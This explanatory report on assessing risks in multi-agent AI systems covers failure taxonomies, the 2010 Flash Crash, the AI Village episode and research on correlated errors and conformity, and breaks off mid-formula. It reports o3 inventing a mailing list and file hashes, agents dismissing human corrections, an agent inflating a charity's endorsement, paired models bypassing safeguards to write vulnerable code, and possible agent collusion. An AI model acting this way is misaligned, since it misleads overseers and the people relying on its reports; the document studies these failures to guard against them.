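# Risk assessment for multi-agent AI systems

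## What a risk assessment of a multi-agent system has to cover

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Assessing its risks means working out what could go wrong, how likely and how serious that would be, and whether the responsible organisation can accept it. Organisations have long assessed machines, software and staff in this way. Groups of agents are harder to assess because a group can fail even though each agent passed its own tests.

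### Agents and their arrangements

An agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats, with little human input at each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature. A large language model does the planning. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as a database query or a payment order, and feeds the outcome back to it. A fixed sequence of calls to a language model, where a programmer has set every step in advance, has no such loop and so is not an agent, though errors can spread through it in much the same way. Verbs like "plan" and "negotiate" here describe output that would count as planning or negotiating if a person produced it, without implying human-like understanding.

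An agent's developer trained its model, its operator deploys and runs it, and its principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The operator and principal are often the same firm, but a travel company may run a booking agent that acts for a customer. A handoff occurs when one agent passes work, information or authority to another. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run of the system.

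The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each agent finishes its part and hands the result to the next, so all the later work builds on any early mistake. In other systems, a lead agent splits up a task, gives the pieces to specialised helpers and assembles the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the helpers generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad split by the lead agent damages all the work that follows. Agents can also work as peers, with no leader. They may discuss a common problem, such as the cause of a factory breakdown, and agree on an answer, with some risk of groupthink. Peers can also have separate ongoing jobs, as when a company's personnel, finance and IT departments each run their own agent, and they may then come into conflict over a shared budget or server.

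If one organisation owns all of these arrangements, it can inspect, change or switch off any agent in them. It cannot do this to other owners' agents that its own agents meet in a market or on the open internet. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) discusses this situation, in which an organisation's agents deal with those of partners, suppliers and customers. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

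A hypothetical motor insurer handles 30,000 repair claims a year. Its intake agent reads the customer's account and photographs and opens a file. Its assessment agent checks the policy, obtains a repair quote and decides what to pay. Its payment agent sends the money. A fourth agent, run by a separate garage network, supplies the quotes and can answer questions about them or revise them. The insurer built its three agents on one developer's model and does not know which model the garage network uses. A member of staff looks at every payment above 5,000 euros and no others. The insurer is thus operator and principal of three agents in a chain, but the handoff that most affects the price, the repair quote, comes from an agent it does not control.

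### Failure modes, risk factors and risks

ISO 31000 is a widely used reference for risk assessment, with guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for any organisation and any type of risk. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to a note to the definition, people usually express a risk in terms of its sources, the events that may occur, their consequences and their likelihood.

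ISO (2018) divides risk assessment into three steps. Identification means finding and describing an organisation's risks, "whether or not their sources are under its control", so the insurer's assessment includes the garage network's agent from the start. Analysis means working out how likely the events are, how large the consequences would be, how far existing controls help, and how complex and connected the system is. Evaluation means comparing the results with criteria the organisation set beforehand, then deciding whether to do nothing, treat the risk, study it further, keep the present controls or reconsider its objectives. AI researchers use "evaluation" differently, for tests of what a model can do.

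A risk assessment has to distinguish failure modes, risk factors and risks. A failure mode is a specific way the system can fail, regardless of how likely or harmful that failure is. A risk factor is a property of the deployment that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure; ISO uses the similar term "risk source". A risk is a failure mode together with its likelihood and consequences.

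Suppose the garage network's quotes already include sales tax. If the assessment agent sometimes adds the tax again, that is a failure mode. One risk factor is that staff check only large single payments, so they miss an error that is small each time. Estimating the risk requires the error's frequency and average cost. If the error occurs in one claim in 100, or 300 times a year, and costs 400 euros on average, the insurer loses 300 × 400 = 120,000 euros a year. An insurer that had decided to tolerate 50,000 would have to act. This annual figure doesn't show whether errors occur singly or together, which matters a good deal with agents. If the garage network changes the layout of its quotes one night, the assessment agent may misread every quote from the next morning on.

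### Why safe agents do not add up to a safe system

Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". This is because a test of one agent shows only how it responds to inputs the tester chose. In the working system, the agent's inputs are the outputs of other agents, which may change in response to what it does.

Two models can fail because of how they interact, and testing either one alone would miss this. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by training one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each convention works in its own country, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40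 for base models without this training. The researchers deliberately chose conflicting conventions, and the models (versions of GPT-3.5) are old, so the 77.5% failure rate is not an estimate of how often agents in use would fail.

A multi-agent system can also go wrong when every agent faithfully serves its principal. If two principals want different things, their agents will bring that disagreement into their dealings with each other, and Hammond and colleagues argue that the results can be very bad even when the agents' objectives are nearly the same. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that because each message changes the context in which the next model works, small deviations can grow over many exchanges even when every model follows its own rules. The paper is conceptual and leaves experimental validation to later work.

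Using several agents can also reduce risk, because they can catch one another's mistakes, and Reid and colleagues grant that voting or averaging may correct individual errors. How much this helps depends on how independent the errors are. Agents built on the same or similar models form a monoculture, prone to the same mistakes, and agents that read each other's answers tend to converge. The result can be a false consensus, in which agreement on a wrong conclusion is mistaken for independent confirmation. The insurer might add a second assessment agent to check the first, but if both run on the same model and both add the tax twice, the check adds very little safety and may give the insurer unwarranted confidence.

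### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most cited taxonomy of such failures is probably the one that Hammond and colleagues, a large group from universities and AI companies, published through the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025. It classifies failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals are identical, mixed or opposed.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as with the two driving models. In the insurer's chain, an intake agent might record the date the customer reported the damage, and an assessment agent might read it as the date of the accident. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. This includes wars, but also negotiations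 over a repair bill that last so long that both firms would have done better to split the difference. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. The standard example is cooperation between sellers in a market where customers depend on them to compete. If the insurer took quotes from two garage networks, the networks' agents might learn to keep prices high without being told to.

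These three are broad families, each with room for many failure modes in the narrow sense. Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors, which can lead to failures more or less regardless of the agents' goals:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, and may have an incentive to keep it that way.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in the links between them, can change the behaviour of the whole group.
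- Selection pressures: training, competition and the choices of users can favour agents with undesirable habits, such as deception.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops that are hard to predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss mutual gains, while the power to make such promises also makes threats credible.
- Emergent agency: a combination of harmless parts can have goals or abilities that none of the parts has.
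- Multi-agent security: large numbers of connected agents open up new methods of attack and new places to attack.

Hammond and colleagues stress that their list is incomplete and that its items overlap. A dispute, for example, may begin because one side knows more, escalate through a feedback loop and persist because the sides do not trust each other. The taxonomy is also limited for practical assessment because it sorts failures by what the agents are trying to achieve, and some failures, such as the insurer's double tax, are errors that have nothing to do with goals. Hammond and colleagues cover failures of competence under the risk factors. Reid and colleagues, writing in 2025 about agents inside a single organisation, put these failures first because they judged that most organisational risk at that time came from unreliable agents rather than scheming ones.

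The distinction also affects how the risks should change as models improve. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to remove much miscoordination, but they don't expect the same for conflict and collusion. Those problems come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing them. An insurer that switches to stronger models could well see fewer misread dates but harder bargaining with the garage network's agent, so it would need to repeat the assessment after the change.

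### Four questions

An assessment that covers all this has to answer four questions. They overlap somewhat, and one event can easily raise all of them.

A risk assessment has to cover emergent behaviour, which arises from interaction between agents and which none of them was instructed to produce. For example, the garage network's agent might learn that the assessment agent cuts every quote by a tenth, and start quoting a tenth higher. The assessment agent might then cut deeper, until after some months the quotes are no longer a good guide to the cost of repairs. Combinations can also have abilities that their members lack. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Jones and colleagues (2024), who split the task of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43%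 of the time. A person directed the split, so the result is evidence of what a combination can do, not of what agents will do unprompted. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of advanced AI agents developing collective goals.

A risk assessment has to cover how one failure would spread. In a cascade, one agent's error or action sets off further failures in others. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues gives an invented example from manufacturing, in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K" and a purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders for ten times the material. Loss of information can do similar damage without any single large error. When Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about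 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some loss is to be expected when the prompts ask for a humorous tone or a teenage audience, and a claims file passes through fewer agents, but the insurer's chain has the same weakness if no agent checks the customer's original account. The assessor should therefore follow a wrong value through each handoff and note where, if anywhere, something would stop it.

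A risk assessment has to identify where agents could clash. Differences in goals are the obvious source, such as the one between the insurer and the garage network, whose agent gains from a high quote. Clashes inside one organisation are easier to overlook. The insurer may have told its intake agent to open files quickly and its assessment agent to avoid overpayment, and each can do well by its own measure at the other's expense. Agents whose goals don't conflict may still compete for a resource such as computing time, a budget or the attention of the one employee who approves exceptions.

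A risk assessment has to cover who answers for each part of the system and who answers for the whole. This includes attribution, which means establishing which agent, and which principal behind it, caused an outcome. Attribution is difficult after the event if each firm holds only its own half of the trace. Hammond and colleagues warn that responsibility can become diffuse among agents, as it does among people, especially when the harm came from their interaction and not from any one of them. Legal liability for such harm is a separate matter, but an organisation can settle a good deal before any harm occurs. ISO recommends that it name the individuals with the accountability and authority to manage each risk. For a multi-agent system, a natural way to do this is an accountability map, which records in advance who answers for each agent, each handoff and the combined output. The insurer could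 easily fill in the first entries, perhaps with the head of claims for the assessment agent and the finance department for the payment agent. The handoff from the garage network needs an agreement between two firms. The entry most likely to stay blank is the combined output, a correct payment to the right customer, because no single team built it.

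## The 2010 Flash Crash: a cascade among trading programs with different owners

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell about 5% in roughly five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next 15 minutes. No news could explain either move. Automated programs owned by different firms did much of the trading. They reacted to one another without any common plan, although they followed fixed rules and so were not agents. Investigators later had detailed trading records to work from.

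Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They published their joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* that September. *The Flash Crash* (2017), a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings at length.

### The afternoon of 6 May

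The fall started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and which trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, after an unsettled day of falling prices, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

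At first the market absorbed the sales. Long-term investors bought some of the contracts, as did high-frequency traders, firms whose very fast programs usually hold a contract only briefly. Arbitrageurs also bought futures, whose price had fallen, and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began reselling, largely to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but added only about 200 contracts to their combined holdings.

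Meanwhile, buyers were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser on how the staff investigated the crash, traces this through the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. In the morning, the book held offers to buy about 100,000 E-mini contracts. That number fell to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40, and about 1,000 less than six minutes later. The offers closest to the current price had stayed stable for most of the afternoon, so a trader who watched only those would have seen little wrong.

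At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when waiting orders would push the price outside a set range, which was six index points in this case. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. The price then steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

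The pause did not cover individual shares, and many of them reached their worst prices after it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Trading firms told the SEC's interviewers that they had hit their internal risk limits, or couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. Many of them cut back or stopped trading altogether.

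### How selling produced more selling

A rule that ties sales to volume is meant to keep a large seller from swamping a quiet market. It works as long as volume roughly reflects how many contracts other people want to buy. On 6 May, part of the volume came from fast traders selling the fund's own contracts to one another.

A hypothetical example shows how the program's sales can keep growing. Suppose unrelated trading totals 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + *m* × *S*, and the program sells 9% of that volume in the next minute.

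| Minute | Contracts sold if *m* = 5 | Contracts sold if *m* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 5,970 |

Sales level off at about 1,640 a minute when *m* = 5, but keep growing until the order runs out when *m* = 15. The threshold is *m* = 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. The seller chooses the 9%, but other firms determine *m*, and the seller has no direct way of knowing what it will be.

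The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or some 2,700 a minute. Nobody knows the value of *m*, which surely varied, and this loop explains only part of the crash. Berman stressed that the program's individual sales did not match all the price moves, and that it sold half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. Its selling did no visible harm once buyers had returned. On Berman's account, the order did its damage over several minutes by changing how other traders behaved. In a second loop, firms withdrew their offers to buy as the price fell, so each further sale moved the price more.

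### The dispute over the cause

The regulators put most weight on the large order and on how thin the market already was. Many commentators blamed the fast traders instead. To see what those traders had done, Kirilenko and colleagues examined the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts over four days. They identified the 16 most active intermediaries by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, and found that this behaviour did not change significantly as prices fell. The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, on calm days or on 6 May, so they had no prospect of absorbing an order for 75,000.

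This doesn't quite clear them of blame. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, as the price dropped significantly further. But the finding suggests that a group of programs can contribute to a crash while working exactly as usual. The study also fits the regulators' account well, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the regulators had based part of that account on an early version of the study, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors.

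In April 2015, five years later, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, and the CFTC (2015) alleged that his trading had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. Sarao used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders a few price levels away from the best offer, where they were visible but unlikely to be filled. He did this to fake heavy selling, a practice called spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted in the civil case to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book. He received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for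 spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not that the crash depended on him. His layered orders left the book at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a different paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as his and later price movements. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash, and found the regulators' explanation sufficient. They acknowledged that nobody can rule out that some program reacted to those distant orders.

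The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving increasingly late. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because the data made sense again. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and Berman's interviews weaken it somewhat, since most of the firms that had withdrawn took their prices directly from the exchanges. The pause remains the more likely cause, but the two events were too close together to separate their effects using this crash alone.

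### Why tests of one program would have missed it

Each firm could have tested its own program and found nothing wrong. The fund's program sold at the rate its owner had set, and the fast traders' programs bought and resold much as they did on any other day. The programs did not pass a false figure from one to the next, as agents in a single team can when one of them makes an error. The risk limits that took firms out of the market protected those firms, as intended.

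A common way to test a trading program is to run it against past market data. That could not have exposed the loop, because recorded volume does not rise when the program sells. A simulated market whose other traders respond would do better, but its designer would have to guess how they respond, because firms keep their programs private. Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers had no access to the programs' specifications even after the crash.

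A careful reviewer could still have asked what the fund's program would do if volume rose while buyers left, and could have added a minimum price or a maximum rate of sale. Berman identified the lack of such limits as one reason the order went through so fast. Adding them would have removed one trigger, but the market would still have been vulnerable to the next large order, because the order book was thin and so many firms were ready to stop buying at once.

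### Halts, price bands and a common record

Many firms had some form of automatic pause of their own, but these went off at different times and in different ways. Berman compared the result to a stadium in which half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. He also concluded that trading stops work better if they apply to everyone at once, and most of the reforms follow that idea.

Exchanges at first paused trading in any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, so price bands replaced this rule. The bands block trades outside a range that moves with the recent price. If trading within the band is impossible for more than 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes, according to *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The bands became permanent in 2019, and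 the exchanges have proposed extending them to overnight trading, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan* notice (2026).

There is also a halt for the whole stock market. In 2010 it required a fall of at least 10%, and the crash did not trigger it. The thresholds are now 7%, 13% and 20%. Trading stops for 15 minutes at each of the first two, unless it is late in the day, and closes for the day at the third. The market reached the first threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2021), a filing that the SEC published, the exchange concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed trading. This is the exchanges' assessment of their own mechanism, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Those lower closes are weaker evidence against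 the halts than they may seem, because prices in 2020 were falling on real news, which a pause does not change, whereas much of the problem in 2010 was the interaction among trading programs.

The 2020 halts also showed how much coordination it takes to stop markets together. The CME had to halt its futures by hand after hearing of each breach on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

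Investigators also had a coordination problem. The CFTC assembled the E-mini data in a few weeks because a single exchange held all of it, but the SEC needed three months for shares because every exchange kept records in its own format. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a common record of orders and trades, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which now exists. Its costs have grown far beyond the original estimate, and the SEC opened a full review in *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The options include replacing it with a different audit trail, according to the law firm Katten's commentary *The CAT's Ninth Life*.

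### What carries over to agents built on language models

The same mechanism can arise with any technology, wherever agents with different owners respond to a signal that their own actions help produce, such as trading volume, a price or the length of a queue. The programs of 2010 were not copies of one another, and agents that share a model may be more likely to act in the same way. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. The committee also warned that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to bring it about, which is a separate danger from price fixing between agents. The committee was describing possible risks and did not report a crash caused by AI agents.

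The speed of the Flash Crash carries over less well to AI agents, because an agent that consults a language model at every step usually needs seconds or longer to act. A cascade among such agents would probably take minutes or days, which leaves time for people to intervene if someone is watching the whole system. Such agents can also read an odd figure in context and query it, which the fund's program could not do. But their behaviour is harder to specify in advance, and they can do far more than buy, sell or cancel.

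The remedies may be the hardest part of this case to apply to AI agents. Every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could halt all trading with a single rule about price. Agents that deal with each other by email or over the open internet have no central exchange that could halt them, and often no single measure like price on which to set a limit.

The motor insurer does have one, the price of a repair. Its payment agent could hold any payment where the quote is far from the recent cost of similar repairs, and stop all payments if the day's total runs well above normal. The limit on the total matters because a misread quote layout could produce a hundred wrong payments in a day, each too small for staff to check. But the insurer can pause only its own agents. If the garage network's agent resends every quote that gets no answer, the insurer will face many duplicates when it restarts.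 The two firms therefore need to agree beforehand what each agent does when the other one stops.

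## The AI Village contact list: how an invention became a shared fact

Unlike the trading programs of 2010, which reacted to one another's orders, agents built on language models constantly exchange statements about the world. A false statement can spread through a whole group. In June 2025, four agents spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up. The harm was slight, but the agents worked in public, so outsiders know more about this case than about most failures inside companies.

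### Four days of searching

The agents belonged to the AI Village, a long-running experiment by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. AI Digest gives the agents open-ended goals and lets the public watch. In June 2025 the agents were o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Each had its own computer, internet access and a memory file. They shared documents and a group chat, which human visitors could join. They ran for about two hours a day, and their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

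During the preparations, o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, o3 told Sonnet to look it up, and Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title, "RESONANCE". All four agents then tried to recover the missing names, and they kept searching even though several people repeatedly told them the file had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk.

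AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, adds that o3 reported hashes for files that were not there. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, so reporting one implies that the file exists. AI Digest warns that the timeline's summary, which a language model wrote, may contain errors.

The agents gave up after four days. According to Tekofsky in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, this took more than eight hours of every agent's time, about all they had at two hours a day. Meanwhile, real people had been signing up through the party's online form. The agents noticed only two days before the party, when Opus checked the form and found eight names. The party took place in a San Francisco park on 18 June, and 23 people came.

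### How the invention took hold

The contact list episode began with a false statement by o3, and nobody knows for certain why o3 made it. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky) suggests a likely cause. When o3 could not find real data, it often made up plausible placeholders, and the warning that the data was fake could drop out when o3 later condensed its notes.

Sonnet's file existed only because of what o3 had written, so it wasn't independent evidence that the list was real. But an agent that came across the file could take it as such, especially since its name repeated the number 93. The export was empty, as it might be if a real list had gone missing, which may be why the agents searched for the list instead of doubting that it existed.

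Shared files and memory carried the mistake from one day to the next. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes how its memory works in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent adds what seems important to its memory file. It condenses the file when it gets too long and starts the next session with that file. Conclusions tend to survive this process, but the reasoning behind them and any doubts about them can get lost.

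By the time people objected, the list was already in the agents' memories, and a correction was just another message in the chat. Kozobarich describes a Village incident, possibly this one, in which agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist and then interpreted a human correction as gaslighting. The search left logs, but these proved only that the agents had searched, not that the document had ever existed. About ten days after the timeline's entry on the contact list, an organiser had to correct the agents again, about sign-up responses that they had recorded as lost.

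A single episode without a comparison group cannot show how often invented claims spread this way. Tekofsky calls the Village an "existence proof", and reports that AI Digest later removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information and that models from late 2025 stayed on task much better. But the pattern did not depend on o3. Late in 2025, the charity Heifer International declined to use a tool that newer Claude agents had built. One of these agents, Sonnet 4.5, told the others that the charity had "validated" the tool. After dozens of emails, the claim had become that the charity was deploying it worldwide. Opus 4.1 had received a refusal of its own, and its memory file contained both the refusal and the claim.

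### Two causes of false consensus

Reid and colleagues (2026) classify the contact list as a drift in shared understanding, because the agents never formally decided whether the list existed. They reserve "false consensus" for cases where agents discuss a question and settle on a wrong answer. But the Village is a clear example of false consensus in the broader sense of agreement mistaken for independent confirmation, because each agent's search made the list look more real to the others.

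False consensus can come from correlated errors or from deference, in which an agent gives up a correct answer, or fails to form one, because the others agree on something else. In the Village, o3 made up the list alone and the others went along with it, so the false consensus came mostly from deference.

Correlated errors can remove the benefit of majority voting. Suppose the insurer has three agents check whether each claim is covered and follows the majority. Each checker is wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases, and exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%. The majority is then wrong in 2.8% of cases, or 840 of the insurer's 30,000 claims a year. If the three checkers always err on the same claims, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, or 3,000 claims, and the second and third checkers add cost without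 improving accuracy.

Real systems lie between these extremes. If half of each checker's errors come from claims that mislead all three, and the other half are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, because voting removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

The insurer also can't tell from the votes whether the errors are independent or identical. A unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time if errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if they are identical, because every verdict is then unanimous.

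### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The 60% figure applies only to the 71 Helm models, though Reid and colleagues attribute it to the full set of more than 350.

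Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option would also attract students working independently. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. The overlap hurts a majority vote whatever its cause. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of these questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

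*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expresses the loss as a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to about *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ) independent votes. In the main test φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so the panel might well do better on ordinary material.

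Better models help with this problem by making fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. An insurer that upgrades all its checkers should therefore see fewer errors in total, though the remaining errors may be harder for the checkers to catch.

### How readily models follow a majority

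Research on deference borrows from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had groups of actors give an obviously wrong answer before the real participant spoke. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) ran a similar test on 11 models with 3,299 reasoning questions. Each model answered alone, then again after six scripted agents had all given the same wrong answer. The largest models in five series abandoned an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone, ranging from 10% for Llama 3.1 to almost 40% for Gemma 2. The average rose to 31.3% when the scripted agents had answered correctly in earlier rounds, which suggests that models are more likely to adopt a mistake from agents with a good record.

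Weng and colleagues report a still higher figure of 47.2% for a version in which the scripted agents were wrong at first and then gave the right answer. The models rejected answers they had got right when working alone, which looks more like lasting distrust of the group than deference to it.

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four small models and found that they conformed more on questions where their initial confidence was low. When the other participants gave varied wrong answers instead of a unanimous one, one model tested this way did about as well as before, so the harm came from the unanimity rather than the presence of a group. This is a problem for anyone who uses group discussion to settle hard cases, because agents are least sure of their own answers in those cases.

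The models in both studies are now old. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) reported lower rates for 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 13.3% of cases, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. Irrelevant labels also affected the rates, and conformity fell to 4.2% when the researchers told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and its peers to "Group Green".

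Researchers disagree about whether a dissenter helps. Zhu and colleagues reduced conformity by adding one participant who disagreed with the majority, even though that participant was also wrong. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, a correct ally with the same group label as the majority made no difference, and an ally from the other group made models more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but a designer should not count on a single dissenting agent to keep a group from following a wrong majority.

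### Too much trust and too little

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported two experiments with more recent Claude models. One tested whether an agent notices that a source is lying. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5, the best performer, stayed near 85%.

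The other experiment used "hidden profiles", a design from research on human groups. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the weaker groups failed because they either did not bring out the decisive facts or gave them too little weight.

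Anthropic points out that no single level of trust can fix both problems. A more sceptical agent will catch more lies, but it will also be more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knows something important. The Village agents made both mistakes when they accepted o3's claim and gave too little weight to the people who knew the list had never existed.

Mythos 5's scores suggest that stronger models will have less trouble with both tasks. But the scores come from simulations in which each group was built on a single model, and even the Mythos 5 groups got about one in seven hidden profiles wrong.

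### Remedies and their limits

Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, so that agents could tell Sonnet's empty file from a list Sonnet had really found. The storage software should write this record, because agents can invent sources too, as o3's hashes show. Even an accurate record helps only if agents act on it, and the Village agents ignored plainer evidence than such a record would give them.

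Corrections also have to reach the places where the error is stored. AI Digest ran all four agents, so it could have deleted the file and removed the list from their memories, whereas a message in the chat left both in place. The insurer could do the same for its own three agents, but not for the garage network's.

Blind voting, in which agents answer before they see one another's answers, directly addresses agents' deference to one another. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small models from five families decide whether texts were harmful. When the models judged alone, their majority vote wrongly flagged 21.6% of the harmless texts. When all six first read the same message, in which six invented peers called the text unsafe, the majority flagged every harmless text. The models rarely followed a push towards "safe".

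But blind voting does not reduce correlated errors. If the errors had been independent, the panel's 21.6% would have been 8.6%. Voting without discussion also does not bring out a fact that only one agent knows. A sensible compromise may be for agents to share their evidence and its sources first, then vote without seeing one another's conclusions. False evidence could still mislead all of them.

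Mixing models from different developers is perhaps the most common advice, and the Village had already followed it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit can be small. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

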